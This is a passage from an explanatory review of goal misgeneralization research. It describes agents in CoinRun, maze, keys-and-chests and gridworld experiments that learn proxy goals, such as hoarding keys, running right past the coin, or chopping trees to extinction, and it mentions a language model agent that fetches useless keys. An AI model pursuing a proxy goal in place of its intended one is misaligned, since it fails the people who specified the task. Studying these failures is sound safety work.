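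But "visit the spheres in the order the partner shows" is a different proxy. An agent with this goal can take a shorter path than the partner, and it can repeat the order from memory after the partner disappears. It loses no reward in either case because the order is correct. The proxy is also consistent with episodes that have no demonstration, if the agent experiments whenever it has nobody to copy. Only a visible partner that shows a wrong order can distinguish this proxy from the intended goal. Dropout changed how often the agent had a partner, but every partner in training showed the correct order.

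The visible rewards failed to help for a related reason. In training, the agent could incur a penalty by straying into the wrong sphere or misremembering the order, but not by copying the partner's order correctly. After a penalty, the best response was usually to return to what the partner had shown. Using penalties to judge the partner would have earned the agent no more than trusting the partner regardless, so training did not favor learning to judge the partner and may even have strengthened the trust.

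Every time the agent entered a sphere at test, it received information that its partner was wrong. Acting on this would not have been hard. With five spheres, two of the four others are correct after any mistake, so even a random choice would have gained a point as often as it lost one. But in training, the agent had never been better off ignoring its partner.

The agent could cope with some unfamiliar partners. In the earlier version of their paper, Bhoopchand and colleagues added random noise to the movements of a bot that was otherwise going the right way. The agent had never experienced such noise in training, but it could still work out the right order and repeat it later until the noise exceeded 30%. Bhoopchand and colleagues find the agent's failure with wrong demonstrations "unsurprising", because it had seen only near-perfect experts in training.

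This case is the best answer to the objection that researchers produce goal misgeneralization by rigging the training. An expert partner is an obvious choice for teaching an agent to learn from others, and nobody chose it to create a confound. But Shah and colleagues had to invent the anti-expert to expose the problem fully, so we can't tell from this case how often an agent would meet such a partner in ordinary use.

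### A case from 2026

Brown and Young more recently extended the idea of the line maze. In their simplest mazes, where the goal is the only object, they trained twelve agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Each agent's goal always had the same colour and shape, so the two were fully confounded in training. A 2025 version of the corner maze by Abdel Sadek and colleagues fits less well here because they mainly study what happens when counterexamples are rare rather than absent.

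Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. They did the same with 96 further agents that had gone through a second stage of training on another object. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although no agent had ever had to choose between objects before. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

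As with the gem, these preferences are not wrong in themselves, because no reward function specifies whether an agent trained on red crosses should prefer a blue cross or a red ring. Brown and Young describe their study as a whole as being about goal generalisation, and treat misgeneralisation as a special case. The agents trained on a single object generally favoured its shape over its colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour.

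## With no counterexample, what decides which goal is learned?

The reward can't explain why Langosco and colleagues' maze agent favoured colour while Brown and Young's mostly favoured shape, because in fully confounded training an agent gets the same reward whichever goal it pursues. That leaves inductive bias and chance. Inductive bias comes from the network's design, the training algorithm and the format of the agent's observations. Chance enters mainly through the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, including the network's initial weights and the training levels. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same inductive bias but may produce agents with different goals.

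### Simple goals and frequent rewards

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it uses simpler features, or features that the network is biased towards. It may also be denser, meaning it gives reward more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love. Eating well is a simpler goal than maximizing descendants, and people achieve it far more often.

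In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier account of the same experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) proposed that the coin agent learned to run to the end because the actions needed are so simple. The agent just moves as far right as possible. They said the same of the mouse that went to the corner. A commenter on their forum post objected that reaching the corner of a maze is much more complex than moving right. The objection seems correct, since a mouse has to find its way around walls whether it is going to the corner or the cheese. The corner can be simpler only as a destination, because it is always in the same place. Density doesn't explain the mouse's choice either, since in training the mouse reached the corner and the cheese at the same moment.

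*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, gives a geometric reason why training might favour simple goals. If networks have only three adjustable parameters and a goal requires one of them to have a particular value, the networks that pursue that goal form a flat surface in the space of all possible networks. If a goal fixes two parameters, they form a line. Training moves through this space and is more likely to hit the surface than the line. The post suggests experiments that its two authors had no time to run, and one commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

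*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of the role of simplicity in supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. It treats learning as compression and measures each rule by the length of its description plus the length of whatever must be added to recover the data from it. The theory predicts that a network will use a simple shortcut until there is enough data for a more complex rule to make this total shorter. Networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark followed the predicted sequence.

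Suppose that "go to the corner" takes 20 bits to describe, "go to the cheese" takes 50, and the corner rule needs 5 more bits for each counterexample. The two rules need the same number of bits after six counterexamples, and the cheese rule needs fewer from the seventh onwards. Without counterexamples, the corner rule needs 30 fewer bits however many levels the training contains. If reinforcement learning works similarly, this would explain why Shah and colleagues' coin agent still ran to the end after almost 100 million levels.

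Simplicity may not be the only influence, though. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay about more advanced AI systems, also considers speed and the number of possible goals of each kind. These influences can conflict, since one general motivation may need fewer parameters than a collection of habits but take longer to compute. The essay doesn't say how much weight each influence has, so we can't use it to predict which goal a particular agent will learn.

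### Making one object easier to detect

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of inductive bias more directly by changing how an agent receives its observations. The agent is a mouse in a maze that contains a piece of cheese and a dish. The intended goal is the cheese and the proxy is the dish, and in most training levels the two are on the same square. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of true-or-false grids called channels. One channel marks the cheese's position, and in the main experiments six identical channels mark the dish's.

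When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only one channel for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust to goal misgeneralization even when counterexamples were rare. Adding channels made the mouse significantly more likely to pursue the dish. The extra channels give the mouse no new information, and apart from them the two objects play the same role in the maze. The reward and the proportion of counterexamples also stayed the same, so the difference must have come from how the observations were encoded.

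A much simpler learner shows how this could happen. Suppose it has seven weights, one for the cheese channel and six for the dish channels, and scores each square by adding the weights of the channels active there. All the weights start at zero, and the learner is trained to give a score of 1 to the square that contains both objects. Every channel is active on that square, so training raises all seven weights equally until each is 1/7. If we then separate the objects, the dish's square scores 6/7 and the cheese's square scores 1/7. The learner strongly favours the dish, although no training example scored the dish above the cheese. With one channel for each object, both squares would score 1/2, and small differences in the starting weights could decide between them.

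### Colour, shape and the random seed

Image channels also mattered in the maze with the yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated why Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Their simpler version of the maze is always 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours and kept their shapes visible to the agent. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours in the original maze, so they were able to train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

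They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. They recorded which of two objects each agent reached first and how long it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, and one moving at random needed 96. An agent heading for a yellow line would step on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

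Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The seed alone therefore determined whether an agent appeared to choose by shape or colour.

They traced much of this to the way computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is a mixture of full red and full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that uses only one of these channels would see the following:

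| Objects in the test maze | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |

An agent that uses only the green channel would choose the yellow gem over the red line because it couldn't see the line, but it would seem to prefer colour to shape. Replacing the red line with a green one would make both objects visible to it.

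Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds because the original textures contained different amounts of red, green and blue, which complicated the results. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. An agent's choice between the two lines also helped to predict its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, accounting for 56% of the variation among agents (R² = 0.56).

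That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which they could detect only through the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents not to misgeneralize, but given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the choice of channel in training can't explain the split, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know what does.

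These results make it hard to say that the original agent preferred colour to shape in general. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several seeds, but they tested only a red line, and their agents might also have differed in their choices if the line had been green. In the earlier version of the experiment, jbkjr and Langosco trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, and it almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. That result can't be explained by lines vanishing from the shrunken image, but the object with the familiar shape was again red.

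### One agent in 500

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White is visible in all three colour channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure colour, and had an unusual preference for purple lines. Two agents had no preference between a yellow line and the white line they had trained on, which suggests that they ignored the blue channel.

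The 1 in 500 figure is only a rough guide to how common such agents are, because a single case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched for outliers using several statistical tools and 22 measurements for each agent, so some agent was likely to be unique in some way. Still, the experiment shows that a few successful training runs may not reveal every goal the same procedure can produce. Developers of large AI models can't afford to repeat a training run hundreds of times to find out.

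### Two proxies in one agent

A single agent can also contain more than one proxy. The coin agent has an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two share most of their network. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected.

In the 950 images that Langosco and colleagues examined, the coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates at any stage of a level. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the end of the level and not with the coin. Its high estimates at the end of a level are weak evidence of this on their own, because even a perfect critic would give higher estimates once the agent had survived most of the obstacles.

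Langosco and colleagues tested whether the actor had learned the same thing as the critic by letting the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. If the actor had shared this proxy, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it, but it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic's proxy was therefore "get to the wall", while the actor's was "move right".

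Training couldn't correct this disagreement because every successful episode ended when the agent reached the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. They add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right one. A critic's estimates therefore don't reliably predict what the agent will do.

### How far the interpretability evidence goes

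Evidence from inside the network is less clear. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) analysed an agent trained on CoinRun and found that its critic seemed to attach value to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco ran that agent with the coin in random places, and it ignored the coin just as theirs did. They then used the earlier study's tools to see which parts of the image raised the critic's estimate, and found that the coin generally no longer did so in the new levels. The original analysis had found one internal feature that clearly detected coins, but in the new levels several features responded to coins together with other things, such as saws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

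Jacob Hilton, the lead author of *Understanding RL Vision*, commented on their post. Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the analysis of its internal features:

- The agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The agent was therefore further from its training conditions than jbkjr and Langosco may have realized.
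- They had used the test levels both to select the most important features and to measure how those features affected the critic. A coin feature might still have had some effect but been too weak for the method to select it.
- If the coin did matter less to the critic, the network might have been detecting it less strongly, or detecting it as before but giving it less weight. Hilton thought that both were probably happening.
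- The method illustrates a feature with the images that activate it most. Coins can appear in most of those images even if the feature gives them little weight.

In their later paper, Langosco and colleagues are similarly cautious about their maps of which pixels affect the critic. The maps suggest that the wall matters more than the coin but don't rule out some role for the coin. The test with the permeable wall avoids these problems because it relies only on what the agent did.

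### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young have made the most direct recent attempt to predict an agent's goal from its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with a model that has only ten changing numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in their mazes. These numbers determine a value for each object. If v(A) and v(B) are the values of two objects, the predicted probability that the agent reaches A first is

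e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object. The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers to make the model more likely to reach the training goal. A fixed table determines how quickly the model comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. Brown and Young estimated this table and two other settings, 57 parameters in all, from the behaviour of 298 agents.

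With their estimates, simulated training on red crosses gives a blue cross a value of about 0.57 and a red ring about −1.34. The formula then predicts that an agent with both in its maze will reach the blue cross first in 58% of episodes, the red ring first in 9% and neither in 33%. The predicted preference is for shape because crosses were by far the most influential feature. But Brown and Young's agent that trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had little preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

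Brown and Young's general finding about shape therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result with the yellow gem. The objects, networks and images all differed. In the largest of the original mazes, a visible line or gem covered only one to four pixels, which left little shape to recognize, whereas each square in Brown and Young's mazes is 16 pixels wide.

The method predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, and it was right in 87.7% of cases across all 298 agents, excluding near-ties. Accuracy was 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. Guessing would be right half the time. These figures come from the same agents they used to fit the model, but its error was almost as low on agents they held back. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also made useful predictions for agents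 with two.

The two-stage agents also show that an agent's training history can affect its goal. When an agent first learned to reach red diamonds, further training on red crosses mostly strengthened its preference for red. It came to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. A version of the model that left out earlier training was correct only 71.7% of the time on the stricter measure. The order of the stages mattered less overall, since a version that treated them as simultaneous scored 78.6%.

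The method still needs many trained agents before it can predict anything, and Brown and Young tested it with only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze. They also trained each agent with a single seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another seed could have changed some of the preferences, so part of the remaining error may be due to chance, which no one could predict from a description of the training.

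## Did keys-and-chests training contain counterexamples?

In the cases so far, an agent could earn exactly the same reward in training by pursuing either goal. The keys-and-chests experiment, also by Langosco and colleagues, is harder to classify. An agent that pursues the proxy goal there can earn slightly less reward even in training, and researchers have described that training in different ways.

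### An agent that collects too many keys

Matthew Barnett suggested the experiment in 2019, soon after Hubinger had called for tests of this kind. An agent moves around a maze, picking up keys by walking onto them and using each key to open one chest. It earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys. In training, keys are scarce and chests are common. Barnett expected the agent to learn to collect keys, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. In a maze with many keys and few chests, it would then keep collecting keys it had no use for. Barnett compared this to people's craving for calories, which were scarce when the craving evolved.

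Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested the keys-and-chests example in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper on the coin and cheese agents. They adapted Heist, another Procgen game, so that the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The reward was the same in both.

At test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these displayed keys and left the remaining chests unopened. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

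The agent's average return was also much lower at test than in training, but this is weaker evidence than the agent's route, because scarce chests take longer to reach, whatever the agent's goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a more direct measure in their own version of the game, the number of keys a mouse carries. Their test levels have only three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably prioritizing keys too much. Their mice tended to carry more keys when they earned little from chests at test.

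### Two descriptions of the same training

Koch and colleagues write that the coin and maze environments each had "a perfect proxy for the true reward", and that keys and chests is a different type of example. In the later version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues say that training left the reward ambiguous in CoinRun and the mazes, but they don't say this about keys and chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, by contrast, describe the earlier environments as a group as having α = 0, which would mean that no training level was distinguishing. They are more cautious about their own version, in which most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They call the levels with 3 keys and 10 chests only "approximately non-distinguishing" and acknowledge that some layouts may significantly disadvantage a mouse that cares too much about keys. But they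 classify levels by the number of keys and chests and ignore the layout. In this game, then, α = 0 means that training had no levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, though caring too much about keys may still have disadvantaged the mouse in some training levels.

Whether keys-and-chests training contained counterexamples depends on what the proxy goal is, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues say is difficult to define.

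### What the proxy costs in training

The simplest candidate goal gives one point for each key and nothing for chests. A mouse with this goal has no reason to continue after it picks up the last key. If it stops there, it misses at least one chest it could have opened with that key. With three keys and plenty of chests in reach, it loses about a third of the available reward. If there was no chest on its route, it earns no reward. Nearly every training level is therefore a counterexample in which pursuing the keys-only goal loses a large share of the reward.

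The real agent did open chests, so a goal that values both objects fits its behavior better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. An agent with this goal still opens chests in training, but it may collect keys earlier than it should.

A small example shows how much reward this loses. Suppose the maze is a single corridor with numbered squares, and the mouse starts at 0. There are keys at 1 and −4, and chests at 2, −5, 20 and −20. Both research groups used a discount factor of 0.999, so a chest opened on step s is worth 0.999^(s−1). The episode ends when the mouse has opened two chests, because there are only two keys.

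| Route | Steps on which it gets keys | Steps on which it opens chests | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use each key at once | 1 and 8 | 2 and 9 | 0.999 + 0.992 = 1.991 |
| Collect both keys first | 1 and 6 | 7 and 14 | 0.994 + 0.987 = 1.981 |
| Collect both keys, then stop | 1 and 6 | None | 0 |

The first route is the best for the intended goal. A mouse that collects both keys first opens the same number of chests but gets a return 0.01, or half a percent, lower.

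Whether this corridor is a counterexample depends on η. Collecting both keys first brings the second key two steps sooner but delays each of the two chests by five steps. That route therefore scores higher under the proxy only if a key is worth more than about five chests, or η is below about 1/6. If η is 0.1, the level is distinguishing at C = 0. If η is 0.5, keys and chests count equally and one route is best under both the proxy and the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing.

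Other corridors do provide counterexamples to the goal of valuing keys and chests equally. Suppose the keys are at 1 and 4 and the two nearer chests are at −2 and 5. A mouse pursuing the intended goal turns back to −2 after picking up the first key, and opens chests on steps 4 and 11. A mouse that values keys and chests equally takes both keys first and opens chests on steps 5 and 12, which lowers its return by 0.002, or about a tenth of a percent.

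An episode in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game lasts at most 128 steps, and a chest opened on the last step is still worth 0.88. A mouse that opens as many chests as it can therefore gets at least 88% of the best possible return, however roundabout its route. Its return can fall below that only if time runs out while it could still have opened another chest. A level where that happened would be a strong counterexample, but such levels are probably uncommon when the mouse has only three keys to collect.

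Keys-and-chests training was therefore partly confounded, with weak counterexamples. Koch and colleagues were right that the proxy was imperfect. It is also reasonable to describe training as α = 0 if C is large enough that small delays don't count. At C = 0.1, neither corridor counts as distinguishing for a mouse that collects keys first, although the loss means they aren't strictly non-distinguishing either.

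If every training level were like the first corridor, a mouse that always collected both keys first would lose half a percent of its return. A corner-seeking mouse loses about as much on average when the cheese is outside the corner in one training level out of 200. A loss this small is little evidence against the proxy, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues' ordinary training went wrong in this game until about 10% of levels had the test proportions of keys and chests. The comparison is only rough, because a small loss in every level may not affect training in the same way as a large loss in a few. Returns also vary between levels for many other reasons, such as how far away the chests are, so a difference of 0.01 is easy to miss.

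### Why keys make a likely proxy

Under the rules of keys and chests, the mouse needs a key to open a chest, so any training that teaches it to open chests must also teach it to get keys. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designers could have put the coin anywhere.

When keys are scarce, the two goals agree almost completely. A mouse with three keys and ten chests in reach cannot open its third chest until it has collected every key. Both goals therefore require it to collect and use all three keys, and they can differ only in the order of these steps. With ten keys and three chests, opening the third chest ends the episode and leaves up to seven keys behind. A mouse that values keys for their own sake then has a reason to delay opening the last chest, much like the behavior Koch and colleagues saw.

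Training should be similar for other useful means to a goal. While the means is scarce, getting more of it almost always helps, so an agent that values it for its own sake does well. Training still contains counterexamples, because the agent sometimes spends time getting the means that it could have spent on the goal, but each one reduces reward only slightly. The agent encounters counterexamples that reduce reward substantially only when the means becomes plentiful.

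The training method may add to the problem. Early in training, when the agent often fails to find a key, picking one up makes a future reward more likely. A critic that has learned this will raise its estimate when the agent picks up a key, and training will reinforce the actions that led there, even before the agent opens a chest. Langosco and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the agent gets keys more often than it opens chests. This must be true of an unskilled agent, since every opened chest uses up a key and some keys go unused. But an agent that has mastered the training mazes opens as many chests as it collects keys, so the difference can matter only while it is still learning.

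The earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, considers trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. It calls such a model "side-effect aligned" if pursuing its own objective directly causes more of what training rewards. A key collector in a maze crowded with chests comes close to this, because it opens chests as it walks around. However, the experiment doesn't show that the agent performs any such search, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim that it does.

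A language model has shown a similar attraction to keys. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, about 97% of the model's actions were optimal, but it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short paths to the goal had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues did not train the model on these grids, so the result doesn't show which counterexamples would have prevented the attraction.

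Even a slight attraction to keys can change what an agent does once keys are plentiful. Suppose a mouse values a chest at 0.99 and a key at 0.01. It is about to open the last chest, but it could first collect seven more keys and come back in 40 steps. The keys are worth nearly 0.07 to it and the delay lowers the chest's value by about 0.04, so it collects the keys first. In training, valuing keys this little would hardly ever have affected its route. At test, the mouse in this example still opens the chest and loses only about 4% of its reward for it.

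*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the damage can be far greater if the means never runs out. The paper studies designers who put the wrong values into the reward function, which is a different mistake from goal misgeneralization, but the resulting goal has the same flaw. The agent waits in one state, passes through a second with a reward of −1, and reaches a third with a large reward before returning to the first to wait again. If the large reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, an agent that repeats this cycle gains 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

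If the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each step in the second state, staying there earns 1 per step, while the full cycle earns about 0.21. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore to stay there permanently, which loses 1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

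An agent that tries to collect every key in a maze will eventually have only chests left to visit. But the agent could never collect the keys shown in the inventory display, and they stayed on the screen until it opened chests.

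## What if counterexamples depend on the agent's own behaviour?

In the keys-and-chests environment, the training setup determined how many keys and chests each maze held. But an agent's training data also depends on where the agent goes, so an environment may allow counterexamples that the agent seldom or never encounters.

A counterexample is available if an agent could encounter it in the training environment, and experienced if it appears in the data the agent learned from. Alpha measures only availability, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify a level by comparing the best policies for the two goals, regardless of what the agent does during training. Suppose one level in ten is distinguishing, but the agent reaches the point of conflict in only one in fifty of those levels. Alpha is then 0.1, but only 0.2% of the agent's episodes contain a counterexample.

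### Monster Gridworld

In Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, the agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets 1 point for each apple and nothing for picking up a shield. Monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point each time it collides with one without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear and the agent loses no points. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. In one illustrated episode, an unshielded agent loses 4 points to monsters in three steps.

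The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. The proxy is to always prefer shields to apples.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length. They excluded the best and worst seeds and tested the other agents on episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. The agents trained on 25 steps picked up more shields and fewer apples. They did respond to the monsters' disappearance, but Shah and colleagues write beside their videos that the agent "doesn't switch completely" to apples.

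The likely reason is that some monsters are almost always left during the first 25 steps, so shields remain useful. Shah and colleagues point out that training did contain the information needed to distinguish the two goals, since the agent earned reward for apples and never for shields. But an agent that picked up a shield often had a higher return because it avoided a later penalty, so training still encouraged it to collect shields.

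Even in 25-step episodes, the agent sometimes lost return by preferring shields. Once it has a shield for every remaining monster, it gains nothing from another, so passing up an apple to get one is a mistake. If it destroyed the last monster on step 20, it would also do better to look for apples, but it would have time for perhaps one or two. In a 200-step episode, it would have 180 steps left and would lose far more return by preferring shields.

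Monster Gridworld therefore belongs between the fully confounded cases and those with clear counterexamples. The short episodes allowed counterexamples, but most were weak, as in keys and chests. The clearest ones were rare because the agent had to destroy every monster in time to produce them. Inspecting the starting grids would not reveal this, since they had the same contents for all three episode lengths. More short episodes would probably not have helped. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, which is 120 million episodes of 25 steps but only 15 million of 200.

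### Tree Gridworld

Shah and colleagues also built a game that never ends or resets. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees, and earns +1 for each tree it chops down. When fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears on a given step is

r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

where n is the number of trees standing and r_min is a minimum, which they set to one in a million. The formula gives these values:

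| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

The intended goal is to chop sustainably, which earns the most in the long run. The proxy is to chop as fast as possible. If an agent keeps about seven trees standing, regrowth lets it chop up to 260 trees in 1,000 steps. If it chops every tree it can reach, it gets the original ten plus any that grow in the meantime, then waits about a million steps for the next one. Unless the agent discounts later rewards very heavily, the game is a distinguishing level with a large loss. Since the agent trained only on this game, alpha was 1.

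Yet early in training the agent experienced no counterexample. It began by moving at random and rarely chopped a tree, so ten trees were usually standing. An agent that chops one tree every 20 steps loses nothing by chopping twice as often, because each tree grows back in about four steps. Until the agent could chop trees faster than they grew back, chopping faster always increased its reward.

Shah and colleagues trained a single policy on 256 parallel copies of the game. Reward peaked and then collapsed. The agent kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and most copies lost all their trees. After a long period with almost no reward, the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it showed almost no attraction to trees when six or fewer were standing and a strong attraction when there were seven or more. Most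 copies then had six to nine trees. Shah and colleagues plot one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other seeds.

If we classify this training by the agent's data, the classification changes over time, even though the rules of the game stayed the same. The data were fully confounded until the agent became skilled enough to destroy the forest. After that, they contained many counterexamples in which the agent lost reward.

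The agent could recover only because of the minimum regrowth. With all 256 copies bare, a new tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, and the agent could learn from what happened when it left that tree standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and never recovered. No action earns a reward on a bare grid, so the agent can't learn anything more from the rewards, and even a better policy couldn't bring the trees back.

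Shah and colleagues treat each moment as a test and all of the agent's earlier experience as its training. They credit the agent with the ability to chop at a given speed, so it could have chopped more slowly. On this view, the case fits their definition of goal misgeneralization. It is less clear-cut than the coin and cheese examples, where training had finished before the agent went wrong, because this agent's behaviour might just be unfinished learning.

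Resets can let an agent make such a mistake and then try again. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. If an agent strips an area bare, nothing grows there again until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy. Unlike the tree-chopping agent, it could ruin its supply in one episode and try something different in the next. The two experiments used different games and learning algorithms, so resets may not fully explain the difference.

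### Policy confounding

An agent can also stop encountering counterexamples because it gets good at its task. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the underlying problem policy confounding. Once an agent settles on a policy, it keeps taking the same paths, and some of its observations become correlated with reward only because it takes those paths. In the coin and cheese experiments, by contrast, the correlation was built into the levels.

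The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to remember it. Reaching the matching goal gives +1, reaching the other gives −1, and each step costs 0.1. A skilled agent moves to the upper row after a green signal and to the lower row after a purple one, then follows that row to the end. After its first move, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because the row it is in indicates the right goal.

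Suau and colleagues trained agents with ten random seeds using PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour. For the test, they put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slide from one row to the other. The agents' return in the icy maze rose at first, as it did in training, but fell once they had committed to their usual paths, because after sliding they could no longer choose the correct goal.

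In the ordinary maze, an agent could also be in the lower row after a green signal, which is a counterexample to the rule "go to the goal for the row you are in". The agents would have met this situation often while exploring, but hardly ever after settling into a routine.

To check whether the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues changed the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much this altered an agent's choices. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected what the agent did at the end of the upper row. The effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared by 100,000. The agent had learned to use the signal there and then lost the ability, although the maze had not changed.

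They also varied how much past experience an agent could learn from. DQN, another training method, stores past steps in a buffer and reuses them. Agents with a buffer of 100,000 steps continued to do well on the ice. Agents with a buffer of 10,000 steps got worse, because their stored steps soon came almost entirely from the same few paths. The maze and the training method were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that a counterexample must stay in the agent's data to be useful. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions were not enough in another of their games.

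In that game, called Key2Door, the agent fetches a key from one end of a corridor and takes it to a door at the other. It earns +1 at the door if it has the key and nothing if it doesn't, and each step costs 0.01. An agent that always fetches the key can learn to head for the door whenever it is near it, without checking for the key. The counterexample is to be next to the door without the key, where the agent should turn back. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated how often this happens as the agent improves:

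| Chance of choosing the best action at each step | Visits to the square by the door without the key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.3% |
| 90% | Almost none |

Suau proposes giving the rare visits more weight. Training can score an action by the return that follows it, or by its advantage, which is that return minus the average for the agent's situation. Suppose an agent moves at random and recognizes only its location. Going to the door scores 1 by return and 0.305 by advantage if the agent has the key, and 0 by return and −0.695 by advantage if it doesn't. Scoring by advantage therefore gives the rare mistake a larger effect than the common success.

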